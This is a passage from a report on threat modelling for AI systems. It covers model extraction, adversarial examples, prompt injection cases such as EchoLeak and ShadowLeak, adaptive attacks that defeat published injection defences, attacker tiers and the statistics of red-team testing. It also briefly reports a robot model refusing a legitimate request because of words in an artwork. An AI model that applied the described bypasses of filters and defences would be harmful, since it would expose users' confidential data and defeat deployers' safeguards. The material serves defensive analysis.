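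Many protections come from the provider's control over access to the model. A provider can suspend an account, log requests, limit their number, refuse service in some countries, fix a flaw or withdraw the model. These measures apply only to the original. The owner of a copy can query it as often as they like without leaving a record on the provider's system. If the provider later discovers that the model gives dangerous advice about a drug, correcting the original does not protect people who use the copy. A safety claim that depends on being able to switch the system off therefore applies only to the original.

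How much model extraction matters to an organisation depends on what it has added to the model. If a clinic uses a supplier's chatbot unchanged, the model contains none of the clinic's own secrets, and extraction is mostly the supplier's problem. If the clinic has fine-tuned the model or given it private instructions and files, the outputs may reveal something that belongs to the clinic or its patients. Analysts can leave extraction out of the threat model in the first case, but they should record why, because the reason will no longer hold if the clinic later fine-tunes the model or gives it private material.

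### Why published attacks are hard to compare

A team that wants to limit queries would like to know how many an attacker needs, but there is no simple answer in the research. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour and examined the 47 that attack image classifiers, the largest group. Only a small fraction of those attacks can be fairly compared with one another.

Papers make different assumptions about the attacker. The attacker may have images from the same source as the original model's training data, unrelated images, or none. They may see only the predicted label, or also confidence scores or explanations, and may or may not know the original's architecture. The query limit ranges from tens of thousands or fewer to more than a million. Papers also report different measures of success.

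One attack might reach 90% accuracy with a million queries, full confidence scores and images from the original source, while another reaches 80% with 50,000 queries, only labels and no real images. The second may well be more dangerous to a company that shows customers only labels, even though it would rank lower by accuracy.

Few of the papers state their threat model, so the reviewers had to infer most of the threat models from the experiments. In some papers, the experiments don't follow the stated threat model. Earlier work also overlooked the advantage an attacker gains by starting from a model that somebody else has already trained on similar data. Several combinations of assumptions have no published attack, and a quarter have been studied in only one or two papers. A gap in this literature is therefore weak evidence that an attack is impractical.

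A team can make a rough estimate of its own exposure instead. The number of responses an attacker could collect before anyone stops them is

$$Q = a \times r \times t$$

where a is the number of accounts the attacker can control, r is the number of queries per account per day, and t is the number of days before somebody notices and acts. With 20 accounts, 100 queries a day and 30 days, a small company would give away 60,000 responses. It could then train a substitute on 60,000 of its own responses and see how good the copy is. This would tell the company more about its own product than any published success rate, although a more skilful attacker might do better with the same data.

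### Defences and their costs to honest users

The simplest defence is to return less detail. Rounding or removing the scores makes it much harder to recover parameters exactly, as with the spam filter, and OpenAI and Google could respond to Carlini and colleagues by changing what their interfaces offered. This defence is less effective against substitute models, since at least a dozen of the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used only the predicted label. With a language model, the copier wants the text of the answer, which the provider can't remove because customers are paying for it.

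Limiting a model's outputs to hinder extraction also withholds information that honest users need. A hospital needs a risk score, not just a label, to set an alert threshold that suits its own patients. Developers use confidence scores to decide which answers a person should check. Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less rewarding, but customers then have more trouble seeing when a confident answer rests on a misreading of the question.

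Query limits reduce r in the formula. They work well against a single account but poorly against thousands. In the Alibaba case, a limit would have had to be below 26 exchanges per account per day to reduce the total, and a programmer can use that many in a morning. No practical limit would protect the spam filter, which can be copied with three queries.

Reducing a, the number of accounts, is more promising. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. These programmes serve people who might otherwise have trouble getting access, so the stricter checks will be a bigger obstacle for a student or independent researcher without the right documents than for a bank.

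Providers try to shorten t by detecting patterns across accounts, such as huge numbers of similar prompts that all concern one valuable skill. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. OpenAI saw the first low-level activity of a campaign on 1 July and had fully disrupted it by 28 July. But banning accounts doesn't recover the responses they have already collected. A provider may also never see a copier who buys other people's conversations with the model, a route Martindale calls elusive.

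False alarms are the main drawback of detection, because almost all customers are honest. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else will flag 22,500 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so about 82% of the flagged accounts will belong to honest customers. Companies that run one prompt over thousands of invoices, and researchers who test models with large sets of similar questions, are especially likely to be wrongly flagged. Detection also requires the provider to analyse what its customers write. Anthropic's post gives no false alarm rate for its own detectors.

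How a provider responds to a flagged account therefore matters as much as the detector. It can ask for proof of identity, which takes an honest customer some time. The NSA, CISA and FBI make a more drastic recommendation, that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make the data they collect less useful. This is clever against a real distiller, who would know to open another account after a ban but not after a slightly worse answer.

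Subtly altering answers is the worst of these measures for honest customers, because they may act on the answers without knowing they were altered. A customer whose account is suspended at least knows about it and can appeal. The damage would be small in marketing copy but could be serious in code for a medical device or advice about a dose. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. This is the right aim, but it depends on telling those customers apart from the people doing the distilling.

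An organisation that builds on a supplier's model tested the model's ordinary responses, so its safety claim depends on the supplier not altering them. The supplier could mistake an automated system that sends thousands of similar prompts a day for a distiller. The assumption register needs an entry stating that the supplier does not alter responses to the organisation's account, with a written assurance from the supplier as evidence. As a check, the organisation can send a fixed set of test questions through the live account every week and compare the results with those from the original assessment.

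## Adversarial inputs and injected instructions

An adversarial input is one that an attacker crafts to make a model give a wrong or harmful output. Someone who has copied a model can use the copy to find such inputs for the original. A team can easily leave this capability out of its threat model if the model did well in testing, because the remaining errors look rare and random.

### Why test accuracy says little about chosen inputs

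If a classifier labels 10,000 randomly chosen images correctly, testers can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar images. But an attacker can search for failures among images so unusual that a random test would almost never include them.

The usual form of the attack is a search for the smallest change δ to an input x that alters the model's output f(x):

$$\min \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

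The search is easiest to follow for a linear model like the spam filter in the previous section, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can shift each feature by at most 0.05. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every feature with a positive weight and increases every feature with a negative one. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.0005, but they all add up:

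$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

If this model were a spam filter, an email with a total of 0.25 would have a spam probability of 56%. The attack would lower the total to −0.25 and the probability to 44%, so the email would get through. The filter would still catch an email with a total of 3.

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.016 (0.0005 × √1,000), roughly a thirtieth of the worst-case shift. A team that tests a model with random noise may therefore wrongly conclude that small changes don't matter. The difference grows with the number of features. With 100,000 features and weights of the same size, the worst-case shift is 50, while random shifts typically add up to about 0.16.

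*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives this result and tests it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction raised it to 99%, although people can still read such images easily.

They also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this explanation. The networks it examined were far from linear even for small changes to the input, especially in the directions that attacks use. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear models but only a loose analogy for deep networks, though similar attacks work on both.

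### Full access, repeated queries and transfer

An attacker with full access to a neural network can calculate its gradient, which lists how much a small change to each input number would change the output. For a linear model's score, the gradient is the list of weights. The attacker shifts the input in the direction the gradient indicates and can repeat this until the output changes.

An attacker without this access can send many slightly different inputs to the live system and keep the changes that help. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on Google's Cloud Vision service that required no knowledge of the model's design or training data. Query limits and less detailed outputs make both these attacks and model extraction harder.

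A third approach is to build a substitute model from the target's outputs, craft adversarial inputs with full access to the substitute, and send them to the target. Inputs that mislead one model often mislead another trained for the same task, which is called transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used this approach against models hosted by three commercial services, seeing only the labels the models returned. The models misclassified 84% of the crafted inputs at MetaMind, 96% at Amazon and 89% at Google. The researchers had set up these models through their own accounts, so they knew more about them than an outside attacker would.

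Transferred attacks also work against much newer models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested altered images on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three models in the GPT-5.6 family. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method tested.

Adversarial inputs crafted against a copy of a model can also fool the original, so an attacker can combine two capabilities that a threat model may have dismissed separately. Suppose an insurer uses an image classifier to spot faked photos of damage. Its analysts might ignore model extraction because the insurer doesn't sell the classifier and would lose little if somebody copied it. They might also ignore adversarial inputs because crafting them takes access to the parameters, which are secret. But a fraudster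 who copies the classifier can use the copy's parameters to craft them. The insurer can dismiss extraction only if nobody would gain from misleading the classifier either.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to copy the model because it is already public. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) studied Magika, a model that identifies the file type of each Gmail attachment so that Gmail can route it to a scanner for that type. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, so that it could go to the wrong scanner. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also got malware past the entire pipeline as a proof of concept.

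Magika's developers had never claimed that it could resist attacks, and had invited others to find adversarial examples. But once Gmail used Magika to route attachments, Gmail's protection depended on Magika resisting attacks. Google has since deployed a hardened version. An attacker with ample resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

### Prompt injection as a missing source of input

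A team building a product on a language model may plan for misbehaving users but forget the people who write the documents, web pages and tool results that the model reads. Prompt injection exploits this omission in the threat model.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, while in prompt injection, a third party attacks through material that an honest user's system reads. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) treats these as different problems with different threat models. The difference matters because query limits and account bans, like the login page discussed earlier, restrict only users.

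*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of the same name in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker has no account and can't query Copilot, but can send an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, follows the instructions, and puts confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

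Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of websites from which Copilot could load images. The researchers at Aim Security who discovered the flaw found a way around each one. None of these measures stopped Copilot from putting a stranger's email in the same prompt as the company's confidential files.

Aim Security reported EchoLeak privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before it was disclosed publicly in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, so EchoLeak shows that a theft was possible in a deployed product, not that one occurred. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

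The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. The data left from the provider's servers, so a company might not detect the leak by monitoring its own computers and network. A threat model that assumes such monitoring will catch leaks would therefore be incomplete.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into the material that AI agents read. Injected instructions can also come from companies. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. The company says it will stop. An analyst who trusted text from large, reputable suppliers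 would have missed these prompts.

### Signs that robots read

The altered stop signs described at the start of this report exploit errors in how a vision system recognises shapes. Robots that use models trained on both images and language can also read words, which gives an attacker a simpler way to influence them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with readable instructions in view of drone and vehicle cameras.

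Attacks using signs succeeded in up to 72.8% of cases against a system for landing drones in an emergency, 81.8% against a driving system and 95.5% against a system that tracks objects from the air. In tests on a real robotic vehicle, the highest success rate was at least 87%. The attacker never touched the vehicle or broke into its software, but knew its task and the developer's instructions to the model, and could test signs on the model in advance.

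Holding up a plain sign often failed as an attack. When pedestrians were crossing, the driving system correctly stopped despite a sign that read "Proceed", but it drove on when the sign showed the same word in different colours. A team that tries a few plain signs and sees them fail could therefore conclude too early that its robot is safe.

Training robots to ignore all written text would create a different hazard, because a robot needs to act on some of the writing around it and the designer can't always say in advance which. In one test in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user told a robot arm to pack a toy. A handwritten note warned that the paint was still wet, but the unprotected model ignored it and went to move the toy. In another test, the words "stop look around" in a nearby artwork made the model refuse a legitimate request.

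### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Many developers test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. This can make the defence look much stronger than it is, because an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs attacks against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

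Their automated attacks all work as a loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores how well they work, and uses the most promising ones to produce new inputs. The researchers implemented this with gradients, with reinforcement learning, and with a search in which a language model suggested changes. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power.

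| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks based on information hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows how it works |
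| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks had given very different results for some of these defences, succeeding as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The rates in the table shouldn't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test where they could. The automated attacker also saw the filters' confidence scores, which a real product could hide. This probably made the filters easier to beat, but it doesn't explain the whole result. The human participants often had limited information, yet they collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

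Researchers had already learned this lesson with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year, with attacks adapted to them.

### What later tests have found

The attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* had a lot of resources, but an attacker with fewer can still get some injections past a defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who saw only whether an injection worked and revised it six times using a language model. With GPT-4o-mini as the target, the success rate against PIGuard rose from zero with fixed attacks to 28%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose to only 4.6%, so the success rate depended on the target model as well as the filter.

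Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was open-ended. A request to change an address is fully specified if it includes the new address, whereas a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets whoever wrote the list choose the agent's actions. An attacker can then add an item that looks like any other. With PIGuard in place, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 54.2% of open-ended tasks, compared with 17.3% of fully specified ones.

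The defences that held up best relied less on recognising attacks. Two of them, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from and stop untrusted content from triggering important actions. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. ROPE reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points in the main tests. *AutoDojo* and ROPE share some authors, so an independent test would be useful.

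*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, although code can detect a known password much more easily than harmful advice.

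Models have become much more resistant to injected instructions. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public contest among human attackers succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The team then built a stronger attacker, in which 16 AI agents share notes and have up to 320 tries in total to find an injection that works. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, withstood this attacker in 66% of 100 scenarios, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1% for each of three open-weight models.

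These figures describe the models alone, because the researchers switched off the additional protections around Gemini. The injected instructions also asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring task. A model might follow such an instruction but refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger. Still, the results show that low success rates for known attacks didn't mean low success rates for a better attacker.

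An attack can also fail because it was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to resist injection, reports trying to test this method with an adaptive attack tool. In most configurations the tool never had a partial success to learn from, so it couldn't improve. The researchers declined to count this as evidence of robustness, a standard other teams could adopt for their own tests.

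### The objection that real attackers use simpler means

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that this is why security staff haven't prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

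They also obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks that security experts had known for decades. In a contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams that finished first and third relied only on their own expertise.

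The researchers examined only pages that the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any adversarial pages that it misclassified with high confidence. A successful adversarial input can produce such errors. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a neural network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Nobody may have noticed pages like that at all. Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients, writing in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

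The objection is more convincing for some systems than for others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) accepts it for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can't see the model or query it freely, and simple random changes are more practical. But in the Gmail case the model was public, and Nasr and colleagues argue that crafting an adversarial input would be easier than disguising malware.

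Prompt injection requires no mathematics, and anyone who can write an email can attempt it. The objection is therefore a reason to rank injection near the top of a list of attacks on a language-model product, and to rank gradient attacks lower unless outsiders have access to the model or a good copy of it.

It also changes how analysts should word the entries. If an entry describes a method, such as "An attacker computes a gradient", a team that judges the method unlikely may cross out the whole entry. An entry should instead describe the attacker's goal, such as "A fraudster gets a phishing page past the filter", which remains true whichever method is easiest. The analysts can then estimate the resources each route requires, including people's time. In the phishing contest, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first,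 a difference that query counts alone would have missed.

### Limiting the input, the error or the damage

Defences can reduce any of the three terms in the earlier formula for expected harm: how often harmful inputs reach the model (f), how often it fails on them (p), and how much harm a failure does (h).

The most direct way to limit a model's input is to stop it from reading material it doesn't need. An assistant that answers questions about company policy may have no reason to read emails from outside the company. A filter is less drastic, but it can remove useful text along with the attacks. In *AutoDojo*, two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half.

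Developers can reduce the model's errors by training it on adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues cut one network's error rate on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9% by generating new ones throughout training. Training with random noise instead left error rates of 86% to 90%, as the linear example would suggest. But Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

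The remaining option is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and to limit what it can then do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that injection in an agent with tools is a problem of authorization, meaning what the agent has permission to do. For example, once an assistant has read a web page, the software around it could block every file edit until an employee approves it. This works even if nobody recognises the attack. The paper warns that developers have mostly tested such defences against fixed attacks too, so the defences also need adaptive testing.

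Limits on actions work less well when a request is vague, because it is unclear which actions the user intended. They also don't prevent output that is harmful in itself, such as false medical advice. For a vehicle that misreads a sign, the equivalent safeguard would be a lower speed or a separate sensor that can trigger the brakes.

If an organisation can adopt only one of these measures for an agent with powerful tools, it should probably limit the damage an attack can do. An attacker can search for inputs on which the model fails, but the organisation decides what the agent has permission to do. Limiting the damage also makes the safety claim easier to check. An engineer can check "the assistant cannot send files outside the company" by reviewing the assistant's permissions and trying to send a file, whereas "the filter catches injected instructions" has to be supported in the assumption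 register by repeated adaptive tests.

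## Deciding how capable an attacker to plan for

Restricting an assistant's permissions does little against an attacker who can bribe the engineer who sets them. No organisation can defend against every attacker, so every safety claim assumes some limit on what an attacker can do. Analysts should choose that limit deliberately and write it down, because otherwise nobody can tell which attacks the claim is meant to cover.

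A usable limit on attacker capability specifies the attacker's access, skill, money, time, number of accounts and number of attempts. "A sophisticated attacker" is too vague, since two colleagues could disagree about who qualifies. For the company that opened its assistant to customers, the limit might be someone with customer accounts but no help from staff, who can adapt published attack tools and will spend up to $5,000 over three months, using up to 50 accounts and 100,000 attempts.

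These quantities have to be consistent. Fifty accounts can make 100,000 attempts in three months if each sends about 22 messages a day, so a daily limit of 100 messages per account would not stop this attacker. The budget allows five cents per attempt, which is plausible for short automated messages but not for messages a person writes by hand.

### RAND's tiers of attacker

Analysts can take some limits on attacker capability from published work. The US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and defined five tiers of "operational capacity" for attackers who want to steal a model's parameters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tiers to the theft of design know-how. Each tier describes roughly the most capable operation it includes.

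| Tier | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Criminal groups, industrial spies |
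| 3 (insiders) | Far fewer resources | Not stated | Access to sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

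RAND pairs each tier with a security level meant to stop attackers in that tier. Level 1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and regular updates. Level 2 keeps the parameters on servers and off employees' own devices, and adds outside security reviews. Level 3 cuts the number of people with access, has them work through software that hinders copying, and requires two independent layers of security. At level 4, the organisation isolates the stored parameters and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. RAND defines level 5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

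The tiers provide a common vocabulary, but they combine skill, money, time and access into one scale. Insiders fit that scale badly, and RAND includes them in tier 3 because defending against them takes a similar investment. An attacker's budget can also be misleading, because a state that has already developed an attack tool can reuse it at little extra cost.

The tiers are also incomplete for a company that deploys a chatbot, because RAND designed them for theft and left out most prompt injection and the poisoning of training data. Anyone who can send an email can attempt an injection, so a tier 1 attacker may be able to hijack an assistant whose parameters are safe from a tier 3 attacker. The tiers don't specify how many accounts an attacker has or how many attempts they can make, so the company has to add both.

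### A published exclusion and its critics

Some security targets explicitly exclude certain attackers. RAND says its level 2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since revised, set a security standard for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with a few other groups with comparable resources, because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm.

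This is a sensible reason for excluding a state that already has a weapons programme, but it covers only that state's own use of the model. The state could also pass the parameters on or lose them to somebody else. The reason also depends on how capable the model is, so it can stop holding when the company trains a more capable one.

The May 2025 version also excluded sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement about a week before announcing that the standard's protections were in place. A requirement does little to constrain a company that can weaken it shortly before having to meet it. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An employee who steals a model might also sell or publish it, so it isn't enough to show that the thief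 personally gains no dangerous ability.

Anthropic deserves credit for making claims specific enough to object to, rather than just calling its models "secure". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the measures needed against the top two tiers may be impossible without a government's help. It is better for a company to openly exclude attackers it can't stop than to claim it can stop them, but it should decide on the exclusion before a release depends on it.

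### How small chances add up

RAND's experts estimated how likely a single operation is to succeed, and RAND notes that the overall chance is higher if many operations take place. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The probability is the same whether one person makes all the attempts or 1,000 people make one each. Twenty accounts can make 1,000 attempts in a day by sending 50 messages each.

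The same probability determines what an attack costs. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. At ten cents per attempt and a 0.1% chance of success, a success costs $100. An attacker who expects to gain $50 from it would not bother, but would if the cost per attempt fell to one cent, because a success would then cost $10.

If a team tests a system with 300 attacks and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of exactly 1%, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time. The rate could still be just under 1%, in which case an attacker who also made 300 attempts would be almost 95% likely to succeed at least once.

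To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts, a team needs about 58n clean tests. The customer in the example above could make 100,000 attempts, so the company would need about 5.8 million clean tests, which is another reason to limit the assistant's permissions.

### What a clean red-team result supports

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out which claims a test with no failures can support. The table gives Kaur's figures for a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, along with the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks would succeed.

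| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests find nothing | Tests needed to cut that chance below 5% | Chance of a success in 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 1.0% |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the test would probably find nothing, yet an attacker who tried 1,000 times would probably succeed at least once. Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. Seven of the eight test sets in the paper are large enough to detect a 1% failure rate reliably, but even the largest, with 2,100 questions, is too small to detect a rate of 0.1% reliably. For the rarest failures, no affordable test is large enough, and Kaur wants developers to say so and rely on other kinds of evidence.

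How many tests a team should require also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, Kaur calculates that the regulator needs 915 clean tests. If "unsafe" means 0.01% and "safe" is again half that, the regulator needs 92,097.

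These numbers apply only to attempts like the ones in the test, so a clean result gives no evidence about kinds of attack that the testers left out. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that prompts within a set resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prompts differ from real attacks.

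Test prompts also tend to come in families of similar wordings, which provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Suppose 300 prompts consist of 30 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. Kaur's formula divides the number of prompts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, leaving the equivalent of about 158 independent tests. As a rough guide, if no prompt caused a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.9% instead of 1%.

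A deployer may not be able to make any of these calculations from a supplier's report. Kaur examined nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and tests.

### Adaptive attackers and independence

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An adaptive attacker uses failed attempts to improve later ones, as in the attacks on published defences in the previous section. Once an attempt works, the attacker can often repeat it or share it, and after that the chance of success may be close to 100%.

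Even a simple search breaks the assumption. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 wordings gets past a filter. An attacker who picks a wording at random each time has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts, while one who tries each wording once is certain to find it.

Dependence can also help the defender. If a program blocks every outgoing file, 1,000 differently worded requests for a file will all fail for the same reason. A team that guessed a 0.1% chance of success per request and applied the formula would then greatly overstate the risk.

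Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, and never succeeds, the team has observed one failed campaign. At 95% confidence, the team can conclude only that fewer than 95% of such campaigns would succeed. Ten failed campaigns, each started afresh by a different tester, would lower that bound to about 26%.

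One adaptive testing campaign can still provide a lot of evidence if it distinguishes well between safe and unsafe systems. In one of Kaur's illustrations, the testers break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A campaign that fails to break the system is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable (0.9 ÷ 0.1). A team would need about 4,400 fixed prompts, all failing, to get as much evidence if each prompt succeeds 0.1% of the time against an unsafe system and 0.05% of the time against an acceptable one.

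If the testers broke acceptable systems 85% of the time, a failed campaign would be only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable system as for an unsafe one. So a red team's record of successful attacks is not enough to judge what a failed campaign means. The team should first try its methods on a system with a known weakness. If the team can't break that system, its failure to break the real one is no reassurance.

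### Attackers who use AI agents

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using AI agent software designed for security testing, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The software works faster than people, searches exhaustively, learns from its failures and costs little to run.

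The report's clearest evidence is about cost and speed. Both affect how many attempts an attacker can make, so a company that assumed 1,000 attempts because people get tired should raise that number. The evidence on skill is less clear. The NCSC said the tools offer "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, but it also described "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if the tools add no new techniques but let more people use known ones, or let attackers use them more thoroughly.

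The NCSC also said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the current tools are easy to detect because they generate so much activity. The rise is therefore a reason to stop excluding weaknesses on the grounds that nobody would bother to find them, rather than a reason to plan for a tier 5 attacker.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skill of two OpenAI models on a well-defended simulated company network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run. AISI had not planted a way in, and the models devised new techniques and built some of their own tools. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

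AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a customer could not simply buy the same service. The network had automated protection but nobody responding to alerts, and it was smaller and simpler than most real ones. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Even so, the result weakens an assumption behind RAND's tiers, that an attacker with little money and time also has little skill. The tier 1 budget would pay for five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Analysts should set the attacker's skill limit separately from the money and time limits, and say which AI models they assume the attacker can use.

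### Why the decision needs a date

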